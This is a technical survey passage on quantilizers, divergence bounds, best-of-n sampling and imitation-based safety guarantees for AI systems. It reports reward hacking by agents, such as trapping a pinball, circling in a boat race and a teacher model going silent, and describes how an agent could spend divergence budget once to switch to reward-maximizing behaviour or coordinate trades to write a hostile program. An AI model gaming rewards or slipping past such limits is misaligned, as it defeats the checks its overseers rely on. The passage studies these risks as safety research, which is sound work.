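$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i c_i(a_i)\Big]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma\Big[\sum_i c_i(a_i)\Big].$$

A thousand 0.1-quantilized decisions then have at most ten times the total expected cost of a thousand ordinary ones. This is a much better guarantee, but Taylor warned that the assumption behind it can be dangerous.

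In Taylor's example, an AI system buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and γ makes each choice half the time. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the system times its sales to spell out the source code of a hostile AI, the computer runs that AI. Each trade has a density ratio of only 2, so the system would be at most twice as harmful as random trading if the costs of individual trades added up. But here the harm depends on the whole sequence of trades, which has a density ratio of 2^1,000,000.

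Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this outcome. A quantilizer that ranks each trade by its immediate profit could write the program only by coincidence. The danger is greater if the agent scores each trade by its contribution to a long-term plan, because the trades can then be coordinated.

Taylor left open whether some assumption about costs could permit independent quantilization while ruling out the hostile program. One candidate is a limit on how many decisions a harm can depend on. If the total cost is a sum of terms that each involve at most k decisions, the factor is at most q^(−k), however long the sequence is. At q = 0.1, the factor is at most 100 for harms that depend on pairs of decisions. The hostile program depends on up to a million decisions, so assuming a small k means assuming that nothing like it can happen.

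### How divergences accumulate

Rényi divergences of every order add up across independent decisions, as *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states. Agents usually choose each action in light of what has already happened, and *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) proves a version of the rule for this case. If the divergence of order α at each step is below some cap whatever the history, the divergence of order α for the whole sequence is at most the sum of the caps.

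Divergences of every order add up over decisions, but their totals can be very different. For example, let γ be a fair coin and let the policy pick heads 60% of the time.

| Divergence | One toss | 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| D_2 | 0.039 | 3.9 |
| D_10 | 0.127 | 12.7 |
| D_∞ | 0.182 | 18.2 |

A max-divergence of 18.2 corresponds to a factor of 83 million. The ratio is that large only when all 100 tosses are heads, which happens less than once in 10^22 attempts under the policy. In a typical sequence, the tails cancel most of the increase from the heads, and log w is usually between 0 and 4.

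A quantilizer has no such cancellation because, with a clean cutoff, its density ratio is 1/q for every action it can take. After ten decisions at q = 0.1, the divergence is therefore 23.0 at every order. This uniformity was an advantage for a single decision, but over many decisions, switching to a lower order doesn't reduce the total.

### Approximate max-divergence

The coin example suggests ignoring sequences with very high ratios if the policy rarely produces them. Choose a threshold s, and let δ be the probability under π that log w exceeds s. Then for any event E,

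$$\pi(E)\le e^{s}\,\gamma(E)+\delta.$$

To prove this, we split E into the sequences with log w at most s and the rest. The first part has probability at most e^s times its γ-probability, and the second has probability at most δ. The resulting bound is an approximate form of the max-divergence inequality, which is the case δ = 0.

A Rényi divergence gives an upper bound on δ. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds x with a probability of at most its average divided by x. Applying this to w^(α−1) gives

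$$\delta=\pi\big(w^{\alpha-1}>e^{(\alpha-1)s}\big)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[w^{\alpha-1}]}{e^{(\alpha-1)s}}=\exp\big((\alpha-1)(D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)-s)\big).$$

This step is standard in differential privacy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) uses it to track how much a neural network reveals about any one training example. In one setting with 10,000 training steps and δ = 0.00001, adding up the Rényi terms and then converting gives s ≈ 1.26, a factor of about 3.5, while an earlier composition theorem gives s ≈ 9.34, a factor of more than 11,000.

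Mironov derives the same relation between s and δ from the Rényi bound on events. The proof gives a slightly stronger result, that π(E) is at most the larger of e^s·γ(E) and δ, rather than their sum. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) covers tighter conversions and credits the best possible one to Asoodeh and colleagues.

With s = 8, a factor of about 3,000, the best order for the 100 coin tosses is about 2.7, which limits δ to 0.8%. The exact δ is 0.12%. If 74 or more heads triggers a disaster, a fair coin causes one less than once in a million attempts, and the policy causes one 0.24% of the time. With the exact δ, the approximate bound on the probability of disaster is 0.37%. The ordinary max-divergence bound is about 69, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

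Bounding a cost this way requires a ceiling. If c is between 0 and B, the same split gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le e^{s}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]+\delta B.$$

A δ of one in a thousand is therefore too high if the worst sequence costs a million. δ also doesn't distinguish mild exceptions from extreme ones. Mironov points out that, in privacy, the same δ can describe a program that sometimes leaks a little more than intended and one that occasionally reveals a secret with certainty. With hidden costs, a policy satisfies the inequality even if it puts probability δ on actions that γ never takes.

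### Small departures accumulate slowly

The approximate bound helps little when quantilization is repeated. After ten decisions at q = 0.1, the set of sequences the agent can produce has probability 1 under π and one in ten billion under γ. Unless e^s is close to ten billion, δ must be close to 1.

It helps much more if the policy never departs far from γ in either direction. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* shows that if log w is always between −ε and ε at each step, then D_α is at most αε²/2 per step. The total for n steps is αnε²/2, which leads to

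$$s=\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{2n\log(1/\delta)}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 decisions, the max-divergence could reach 100. But at δ = 10⁻⁶, s is about 5.8, which corresponds to a factor of about 320. A quantilizer doesn't meet the condition, because it gives discarded actions zero probability.

An agent can get a tighter bound over many decisions by quantilizing at random times. Suppose it faces 1,000 decisions and, before each one, has a 1% chance of quantilizing at q = 0.1 and otherwise samples from γ. Its density ratio is 1.09 on the top tenth of actions and 0.99 on the rest. It quantilizes ten times on average, so its expected score is the same as if it quantilized ten decisions on a fixed schedule. The fixed schedule has a KL divergence of 23, and the random one has a KL divergence of 0.44. With s = 5, the random schedule gives any event a probability of at most about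 150 times its probability under γ, plus at most 0.0034%, whereas the factor for the fixed schedule is ten billion.

The random schedule protects against harms that depend on a pattern, because the agent's good choices are hard to tell apart from the ordinary ones around them. But its max-divergence is 86, which is worse than the fixed schedule's. A designer without a ceiling on the cost can't use the approximate bound and would have to rely on the max-divergence.

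### Quantilal control

So far, the agent's earlier actions have not affected the situations it faces later. In many tasks they do, and capping the density ratio of each action may then allow a lot of harm. Suppose a robot falls into a pit if it steps left ten times in a row, and γ steps left with probability 1/2 at each step. A policy that always steps left has a density ratio of 2 at each step, but over ten steps it is 1,024 times as likely as γ to reach the pit.

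Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control addresses this by comparing the states that the two policies visit. It uses a finite Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let Z_π(s) be the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s at a random time, where the discount makes later times less likely. Let Z_γ be the same distribution for the base policy γ.

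Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost is a nonnegative penalty on each state, and that it adds up over time with the same discount as the reward. The designer knows only that its average under Z_γ is at most η. As in Taylor's one-decision game, the adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state with the largest ratio, so the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R]-\eta\,\exp\!\big(D_\infty(Z_\pi\|Z_\gamma)\big),$$

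where R is the proxy reward for being in a state.

The agent has to travel between states, so it can't freely choose a distribution over them, and the best policy is no longer to sample from the top fraction of γ. As in ordinary planning, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state and the time, or only on the state if the discount is geometric. But this policy may have to randomize, and it can depend on where the agent starts, unlike an ordinary optimal policy. The guaranteed value varies continuously with the rewards, the transition probabilities and η. If the base policy depends only on the current state, the guaranteed value also converges as the discount disappears.

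Kosoy first gave an algorithm that approximates the best policy in polynomial time. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then replaced it with a single linear program that finds the policy exactly. Its variables are the guaranteed value V and the frequencies f(s,a) with which the agent is in state s and takes action a. Write f(s) for the total over actions, d for the discount factor, p₀ for the starting distribution and T for the transition probabilities. The program maximizes V subject to

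$$f(s')=(1-d)\,p_0(s')+d\sum_{s,a}T(s'|s,a)\,f(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s',$$

$$V\le\sum_{t}R(t)f(t)-\eta\,\frac{f(s)}{Z_\gamma(s)}\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ that } \gamma \text{ visits}.$$

The frequencies must also be nonnegative, and zero in states that γ never visits. The first condition ensures that some policy could produce these frequencies. Each inequality in the second condition covers the case where the adversary puts the whole penalty on state s. The agent then takes action a in state s with probability f(s,a)/f(s).

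This is efficient relative to the number of states, but that number may be enormous. In Taylor's trading example, a state that records only the current price leaves out the file, so the penalty can't depend on it. Adding the file's contents to the state lets the penalty depend on them and the max-divergence reflect the hostile program, but it also creates more than 2^1,000,000 states, too many for any computer to list. The computation also requires the transition probabilities, and Kosoy left the case in which the agent has to learn them to future work.

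Laidlaw and colleagues compared occupancy measures for the same reason. In some of their environments, they struggled to find a penalty on actions that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement. In the correlated-proxy game of Liu and colleagues, the assumed size of the true reward's variation does not affect the best policy, whereas the choice of η does in Kosoy's game. Liu and colleagues also find that robustness depends heavily on estimating the visit frequencies accurately. Accurate estimates are likely to matter even more for Kosoy's penalty, because underestimating Z_γ for one rare state can change the largest ratio.

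### Quantilizing when the reward is corrupted

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, so the robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands there. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward per step an agent gets on average than one that knows the environment. All rewards are between 0 and 1.

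Without further assumptions, no agent can do well. For every environment, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the two apart, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that for any t, at most a fraction t of the states have a reward below t, which means high rewards are common.

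Even then, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. So can a Bayesian agent that knows about the corruption and maximizes expected true reward. If its observations don't reveal which states are corrupt, it comes to prefer a particular observed reward, and the state with that reward may be corrupt.

Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least t, and stays there. At least (1−t)N states qualify, and at most m of them are corrupt. In the worst case the corrupt ones are worth nothing and the others are worth t, so the average true reward is at least

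$$t\left(1-\frac{m}{(1-t)N}\right).$$

The best threshold is t = 1 − √(m/N), which gives

$$\text{regret}\le 1-\left(1-\sqrt{m/N}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. This follows from the quantilizer's guarantee for events, with a uniform base distribution over states. The agent samples from at least the top 3.2% of states, so its probability of choosing a corrupt one is at most 0.001/0.032, or about 3%. Accepting a reward slightly below the maximum adds about another 0.03 to the bound.

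The factor doesn't multiply over time because the agent makes only one random choice, but a bad choice is permanent. In the worst case, the agent has a 3.2% chance of earning nothing for the rest of its life, which an average regret of 0.06 doesn't show.

Everitt and colleagues show that other kinds of randomness can be much less effective. In their example, one action leads to a good state with a reward of nearly 1, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state that appears slightly better. A softmax policy over actions spends almost all its time in the corrupt state, while their quantilizer, which samples from states, chooses each state half the time. The difference comes mostly from the base distribution. A quantilizer that sampled uniformly from actions would do as badly as the softmax policy, and a softmax policy over states would do about as well as their quantilizer. Rarity among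 states is also a weaker reason for trust than rarity in human behaviour, because it depends on how the designer divides the world into states.

The result is harder to extend to tasks where the agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies may not help, because they might all get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version looks for policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, and picks each with probability proportional to the size of its set. Its regret bound is often weak, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling gets only a little reward from each state. Everitt and colleagues say this version is unsuitable for practical use, because it requires an estimate of the value of every policy that depends only on the current state.

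They are more hopeful about particular cases. In the boat-racing game, circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so they suggest a quantilizer could give up about that much of its score and choose at random from a large range of winning strategies.

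## Best-of-n sampling, softmax policies and learned base distributions

The definition of a quantilizer assumes that the agent can rank everything its trusted source might do, but a language model has far too many possible responses to rank. Developers can instead draw samples and score them, or train a new model, but only some of the resulting policies keep the 1/q guarantee.

### Quantilizing with samples

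Suppose an agent draws N actions from γ, ranks them by proxy score and picks one at random from the top qN, where qN is a whole number. Each draw has an expected hidden cost of E_γ[c], so together the N draws have an expected cost of N times that. No cost is negative, so the top qN draws can't cost more than all N of them, and the agent takes just one of the qN. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\frac{N\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{qN}=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

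This is the quantilizer's guarantee, and it holds for any N. A small N only lowers the proxy score. The table shows this for q = 0.1, where an action's rank is the fraction of γ that scores below it.

| Actions drawn | Actions kept | Average rank of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.929 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.946 |
| Exact 0.1-quantilizer | | 0.950 |

An agent can also use one batch of samples to estimate the cutoff score, then keep drawing until an action scores above it. If the cutoff is the tenth-best score out of 100, it will sometimes be too high, which makes the top-ranked actions 11.1 times as likely as under γ. Using the eleventh-best score brings the ratio back to 10, because a fresh draw above that score has the same distribution as a random pick from the ten samples above it.

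Sampling takes more compute as q falls. A 0.001-quantilizer needs about a thousand draws per decision, which provide about 10 bits of selection. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is probably uncompetitive with training a bigger model for longer. A commenter replied that developers might avoid the extra compute per decision by filtering a model's outputs once and training a student model on the results.

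### Training on the best demonstrations

A student model trained on the top fraction of the data only approximates a quantilizer, and nothing caps its density ratio. In a 2026 comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, an author of a proposal for risk-averse AI systems called training a quantilizer an open problem.

Carey tried the direct approach in three simulated environments. People played games in each one, and Carey kept the fraction q of games with the highest proxy scores and trained a neural network to predict the players' actions in them.

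| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Minus one per time step |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Duration plus distance travelled |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

In three environments, Carey compared quantilizers, with q from 0.5 to 0.01, against an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy. The reinforcement learning agent gamed the proxy in every environment. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the reinforcement learning agent in all three environments.

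The comparison with imitation was much less favourable. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat the imitator. Quantilizers with a larger q did about as well as imitation there and somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Each result comes from five training runs.

Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the hidden cost can't be negative, so the 1/q guarantee applies only there. Carey had expected quantilizers to do best in this game, and the small number of demonstrations may be part of the reason they didn't. At q = 0.01, the network had about four pinball games to learn from, compared with 38 in Hopper.

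The success in Hopper is also weak evidence for the theory. The network predicted whether a player would push each joint backwards, forwards or not at all, and the agent applied the average of these predictions. If players push forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the average is no push, which no player chose, so the policy's density ratio can be unbounded. The agent did well because the demonstrations with the most forward lean also happened to have high true scores.

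Another comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested feeding a model's outputs back to it as training data, so that its standard for good work gradually rises. If each round keeps the top half of the outputs and the model learns their distribution perfectly, ten rounds are equivalent to quantilizing the original model once at q = 1/1,024. The factor in the guarantee grows from 2 after one round to 1,024 after ten, even though each round's factor is only 2 relative to the previous round's model.

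### Best-of-n

Best-of-n keeps the top-scoring of n draws, which makes it a sampled 1/n-quantilizer that uses the fewest possible draws. Its expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times that of γ. The proof doesn't use the ranking, so the same bound applies to any rule that returns one of n draws.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each action when no two actions have the same score. Let F(a) be the γ-probability of scoring no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the γ-probability of scoring strictly lower. Best-of-n returns a when all n draws score no higher than a but not all of them score lower, so

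$$\pi(a)=F(a)^n-F^-(a)^n.$$

The slope of xⁿ is at most n between 0 and 1, so this difference is at most nγ(a), which confirms the cap on the density ratio.

With best-of-10 sampling, the stock trader corners a stock 40% of the time, trades on news 57% and holds the index fund 3%. The largest density ratio is 8.0, compared with 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer, and the expected hidden cost is 6.6, compared with 8. Best-of-10 has a lower expected proxy score than the quantilizer (8.3 versus 9) but a higher expected true value (1.7 versus 1.0).

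With a continuous range of scores, the density ratio of best-of-n at rank u is n·u^(n−1). It rises smoothly to n at the top rank, whereas the quantilizer's ratio jumps from 0 to 1/q at the cutoff. The following table compares several policies at n = 100. The softmax policy in the last row weights actions exponentially by rank, with the weighting chosen so that its average rank matches that of best-of-100.

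| Policy | Average rank | Largest density ratio | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 0.990 | 100 | 3.62 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0.995 | 100 | 4.61 |
| 0.0198-quantilizer | 0.990 | 50.5 | 3.92 |
| Softmax over ranks | 0.990 | 101 | 3.62 |

Best-of-100 and the 0.01-quantilizer have the same worst-case factor, but the quantilizer's average rank is higher. A quantilizer needs a factor of only 50.5 to match the average rank of best-of-100, so best-of-n has about twice the worst-case cost of a quantilizer with the same average rank. However, best-of-100 has a lower KL than that quantilizer. Its KL is almost exactly that of the softmax policy with the same average rank, which is the lowest possible. A developer who knows only the average hidden cost should therefore quantilize, while one who is confident that hidden costs have light tails loses almost nothing by using best-of-n.

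A 1% quantilizer and best-of-100 sampling differ most just below the top-ranked actions. Best-of-100 picks an action from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. If hidden costs are spread evenly over the top 1% and average 1 under γ, the quantilizer's expected cost is 100 and best-of-100's is 63. If the costs all fall in the top 0.01%, both have an expected cost of about 100.

The n-fold guarantee is useful only if the average cost is finite. Kwa and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which the proxy score was the sum of a true value and an independent error. They varied n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each setting. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen sample kept rising as n increased. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which are always positive and have an infinite mean, it never rose significantly above zero. The guaranteed bound for the Lévy errors is infinite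 even at n = 1, so it doesn't limit the cost.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base distribution

Researchers often compare training methods by plotting the reward each one achieves against its KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-n, many of them calculated the divergence as

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better output, and its KL divergence approaches log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. For the stock trader at n = 10, the true divergence is 1.22 and the formula gives 1.40.

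The formula overstates the divergence when the n draws are likely to include repeats. If no response has a γ-probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 100 and no response more likely than one in a million, the error is at most about 0.02. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts, which a model almost never writes twice, and poor for short answers. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the γ-probability of the chosen response. They conjecture that it is never too low on average, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with this.

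Overstating the divergence loosens a bound on the hidden cost but leaves it valid. It also distorts comparisons by making best-of-n appear to have moved further from the base model than it has.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a proof that covers the other divergences as well. It represents each score as an increasing function of an exponential random variable, so the highest score corresponds to the largest of n exponential variables. Divergences never grow when the same function is applied to both distributions, so the divergences between the exponential variables are upper bounds. For order α the bound is

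$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)\le\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1},$$

and for χ² it is (n−1)²/(2n−1). The bounds are exact when scores are continuous and each response has its own score. At n = 100, D_2 is 3.92 and χ² is 49.3. The centred χ² bound therefore lets best-of-100 raise the expected hidden cost by at most 7.0 standard deviations, compared with 9.9 for the 0.01-quantilizer.

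Mroueh also applies the sub-Gaussian KL bound to the reward instead of the cost. If the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the base model, no training method can raise its average by more than σ√(2·KL). For best-of-100 this bound is 2.69σ, and with normally distributed rewards the actual gain is 2.51σ. Earlier experiments had found that reward grows like the square root of KL, and the bound explains why better algorithms can't make it grow faster.

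The ceiling can be lower if the reward also has sub-Gaussian tails under the trained policy, with some constant σ_π. For any order between 0 and 1, Mroueh proves that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_\gamma[U]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\big((1-\alpha)\sigma_\pi^2+\alpha\sigma^2\big)\,D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)}{\alpha}}.$$

Suppose rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under γ, and training moves them to a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The KL bound allows a gain of 2.15, and letting the order approach 0 lowers this to 2.10. The refinement is modest here, and it is hard to use for hidden costs because it requires knowing how rare large costs are under the trained policy, which is what the bounds are supposed to establish.

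Both inequalities give upper bounds on the increase in reward, so neither guarantees an increase. Mroueh extends them to the true reward by subtracting a term for the proxy's overstatement. If that overstatement grows quickly enough as the policy moves away from γ, the upper bound on the true reward eventually falls, which would match the decline in earlier experiments. Mroueh and Nitsure presented a later version of this work, under the same title, at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

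### Density ratios of softmax policies

When the KL penalty has multiplier β, the density ratio of the resulting softmax policy is

$$w(a)=\frac{e^{U(a)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{U/\beta}]}.$$

If U is always between 0 and B, the numerator is at most e^(B/β) and the denominator is at least 1. So w is at most e^(B/β), and the expected hidden cost is at most e^(B/β) times its average under γ.

The largest ratio gets closer to this limit when high scores are rarer. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the largest ratio is only 10, the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer. But if one response in a million scores 1 and the rest score 0, the softmax policy gives that response 2.2% of the time, about 21,600 times as often as γ. A response that scores high by exploiting a flaw in the reward model could easily be this rare.

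If U is unbounded, the density ratio is unbounded too. Suppose scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and β is 1. The KL divergence is only 0.5, but a response that scores 5 standard deviations above average becomes 90 times as likely, and one 10 above becomes 13,000 times as likely. Mroueh notes that most reward models have no built-in limit, because their last layer outputs a raw number.

An agent can restore a cap on the density ratio by drawing n responses from γ and picking one with probability proportional to e^(U/β). Because it returns one of n draws, no response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under γ. With n = 100, the one-in-a-million response from the earlier example appears about once in 10,000 attempts, instead of 2.2% of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* points out that imitating the full softmax policy by sampling could take about e^(B/β) draws.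 A developer who selects among samples therefore can't reach an extreme density ratio without an enormous number of draws. Training has no such limit, because changing a model's weights can make a rare response common without extra computation per response.

The ratio also grows if developers train in stages and measure the KL penalty against the model from the previous stage. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by e^(U/β) again, so ten stages at β = 1 produce the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1, even if the divergence at each stage is small.

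Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, try to reduce reward hacking by adjusting the temperature of the base model before applying the softmax weights. Lowering the temperature raises every γ-probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results. With a power of 1.5, a probability of one in a million shrinks by a factor of 1,000 before rescaling, and a probability of one in a hundred by a factor of 10. This counteracts the softmax policy's tendency to favour rare responses with high scores. It also makes common responses more common than under γ, so it helps only if hidden costs are concentrated on rare ones.

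### How many samples to draw

A larger n gives best-of-n more good responses to choose from and more chances to find errors in the proxy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* works out this trade-off when the reward model's root-mean-square error under γ is ε. The order-2 bound limits the average size of the error under best-of-n to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n^2}{2n-1}}\;\varepsilon\le\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

The other part of the shortfall comes from the chance that none of the n responses is as good as those from some better policy. It shrinks like C/n, up to a logarithmic factor, where C is 1 + χ² for the better policy. C is small when γ often produces the kind of response the better policy would choose. The paper calls this good coverage.

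Balancing the two parts gives an n that scales as ε^(−2/3) and a shortfall that scales as ε^(2/3). The paper proves that best-of-n can't do better than this in the worst case, whereas the best possible algorithm has a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is roughly 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best possible algorithm, ignoring constants.

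Best-of-n is nearly optimal when the better policy it is compared with has a bounded density ratio, not just a small χ². For example, a policy that quantilizes by true value has a density ratio of 1/q on everything it chooses, and best-of-n can compete with it using about (1/q)·log(1/ε) draws.

The paper's alternative, sampling from the optimal policy for a χ² penalty, avoids this limitation. With the right multiplier, its shortfall stays within a bound proportional to ε, even with extra draws.

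The experiments used four small language models, four reward models and three sets of questions with checkable answers. Each question had 20,000 responses. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over one of the language models, Phi-3-Mini, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder problems (MATH).

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, χ² method | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, χ² method |
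|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The clearest difference is for the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where selecting from 8,192 responses was worse than taking the first one. Many of the other differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the χ² method, because the researchers chose its best multiplier but fixed n at 8,192. They suspect that best-of-n did well because answers were either right or wrong. A policy that follows γ restricted to right answers has the same density ratio to γ on every right answer, and best-of-n is close to optimal when the ratio is constant in this way.

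*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n's sampling but makes the selection more pessimistic. Its method is based on random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. Prediction errors are large on unfamiliar inputs, so they can indicate that a score may be unreliable. The paper proves that this improves on best-of-n in a simplified model of language and rewards. Since the agent still returns one of n draws, the n-fold guarantee holds even if the prediction errors fail to identify unreliable scores.

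### When the base distribution is learned

All of these policies start from samples of γ. If γ is human behaviour, an agent can't sample from it and has to use a model trained to imitate people. Call the model's distribution γ̂. Suppose γ̂ never gives an action more than e^δ times its true probability under γ. A quantilizer based on the model then satisfies

$$\pi(a)\le\frac{\hat\gamma(a)}{q}\le\frac{e^\delta}{q}\,\gamma(a),$$

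so its expected hidden cost is at most e^δ/q times the human average. A model that at most doubles the probability of any action doubles the bound. The same factor applies to best-of-n and to any other policy with a capped density ratio, because ratios multiply and max-divergences therefore add.

Training a language model minimizes the reversed divergence, KL(γ‖γ̂), which doesn't control this ratio. It hardly penalizes the model for occasionally doing something people never do. If the model takes such an action one time in 10,000, KL(γ‖γ̂) can be as low as 0.0001, but a 0.01-quantilizer based on the model could take the action 1% of the time.

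A small KL divergence does give a weaker bound. If people never cause a disaster, the model causes it with probability at most KL(γ‖γ̂), so the quantilizer causes it with probability at most KL(γ‖γ̂)/q. This bound is useful only if the divergence is far smaller than q. For a text of 500 tokens, a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5.

Knowing the policy's divergence from the model doesn't help either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that KL has no triangle inequality. The policy and the trusted source can both be arbitrarily close to the model while the policy's KL divergence from the trusted source is infinite. This happens when the policy and the model both occasionally do something the trusted source never does.

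One way around the problem is to treat the model as the base distribution and have people review samples of its output instead of samples of human behaviour. The 1/q guarantee then applies without correction, but it is only useful if the model's own average hidden cost is low. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives reasons to doubt this. A language model prompted to describe what a good and extremely capable person would do could instead portray someone who wrongly believes they are good, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a person. As q falls, the agent searches further into the model's unlikely outputs, where such characters are more common. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers when the base distribution is already safe, not to make an unsafe one safer, and considered an unsafe base a bigger problem than the effect of filtering.

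### Imitation in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues prove that an idealized imitator gets safer extremely slowly as it learns from more human data. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates on what it observes. A reinforcement learning agent then maximizes a reward subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator.

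For any hypothesis about the demonstrators, there is a modified version in which they behave the same way until some event that has never happened, then switch to maximizing the reward. Both hypotheses fit the data equally well. If the modification adds 30 bits to the program, the imitator keeps giving the modified version about a billionth of the weight of the original, however much data it has seen. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about one in a billion. An agent can then switch to that behaviour for good with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats.

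The number of extra bits depends on how simply the reward, the event and one other number can be described. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, and the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

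A cap on the max-divergence reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose the switch has probability 2^(−30) under the imitator. A policy with a KL cap of log 100 can switch about 25% of the time, while a 0.01-quantilizer over whole sequences can switch at most one time in ten million. But a quantilizer with q of 2^(−30) or less could switch every time, even if the humans it imitates never would.

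Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write the teacher's lines, rewarding it for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited the second model's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 over each 256-token conversation.

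With a KL budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also gave empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few turns, because Mixtral predicted more silence once the conversation had gone silent. The agents with a budget of 10 did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as the judge, preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time over those produced with a budget of 20 and 85% of the time over those produced with a budget of 10.

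A policy that always behaves in some way has a KL divergence of at least 10 from any source that behaves that way less than once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. They didn't measure the human rate. Silence is also harmless compared with the behaviour the theory warns about, and Mixtral is far from an ideal imitator. The experiment does show that an agent can use KL budget once to start an unlikely pattern and then continue it with little additional KL. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent turns stayed the same or rose although the average KL per token was lower, so a limit on KL per token can still allow a large change in behaviour.

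### An imitator that never overestimates

The guarantee would hold in full if the imitator never gave any action more than its true probability (δ = 0). Cohen and colleagues describe such an imitator, from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps the set of hypotheses that remain plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the set contains the true description of the demonstrators, that probability can't exceed the true one. A designer can make the chance that the true hypothesis ever drops out as small as desired by choosing how many hypotheses to keep.

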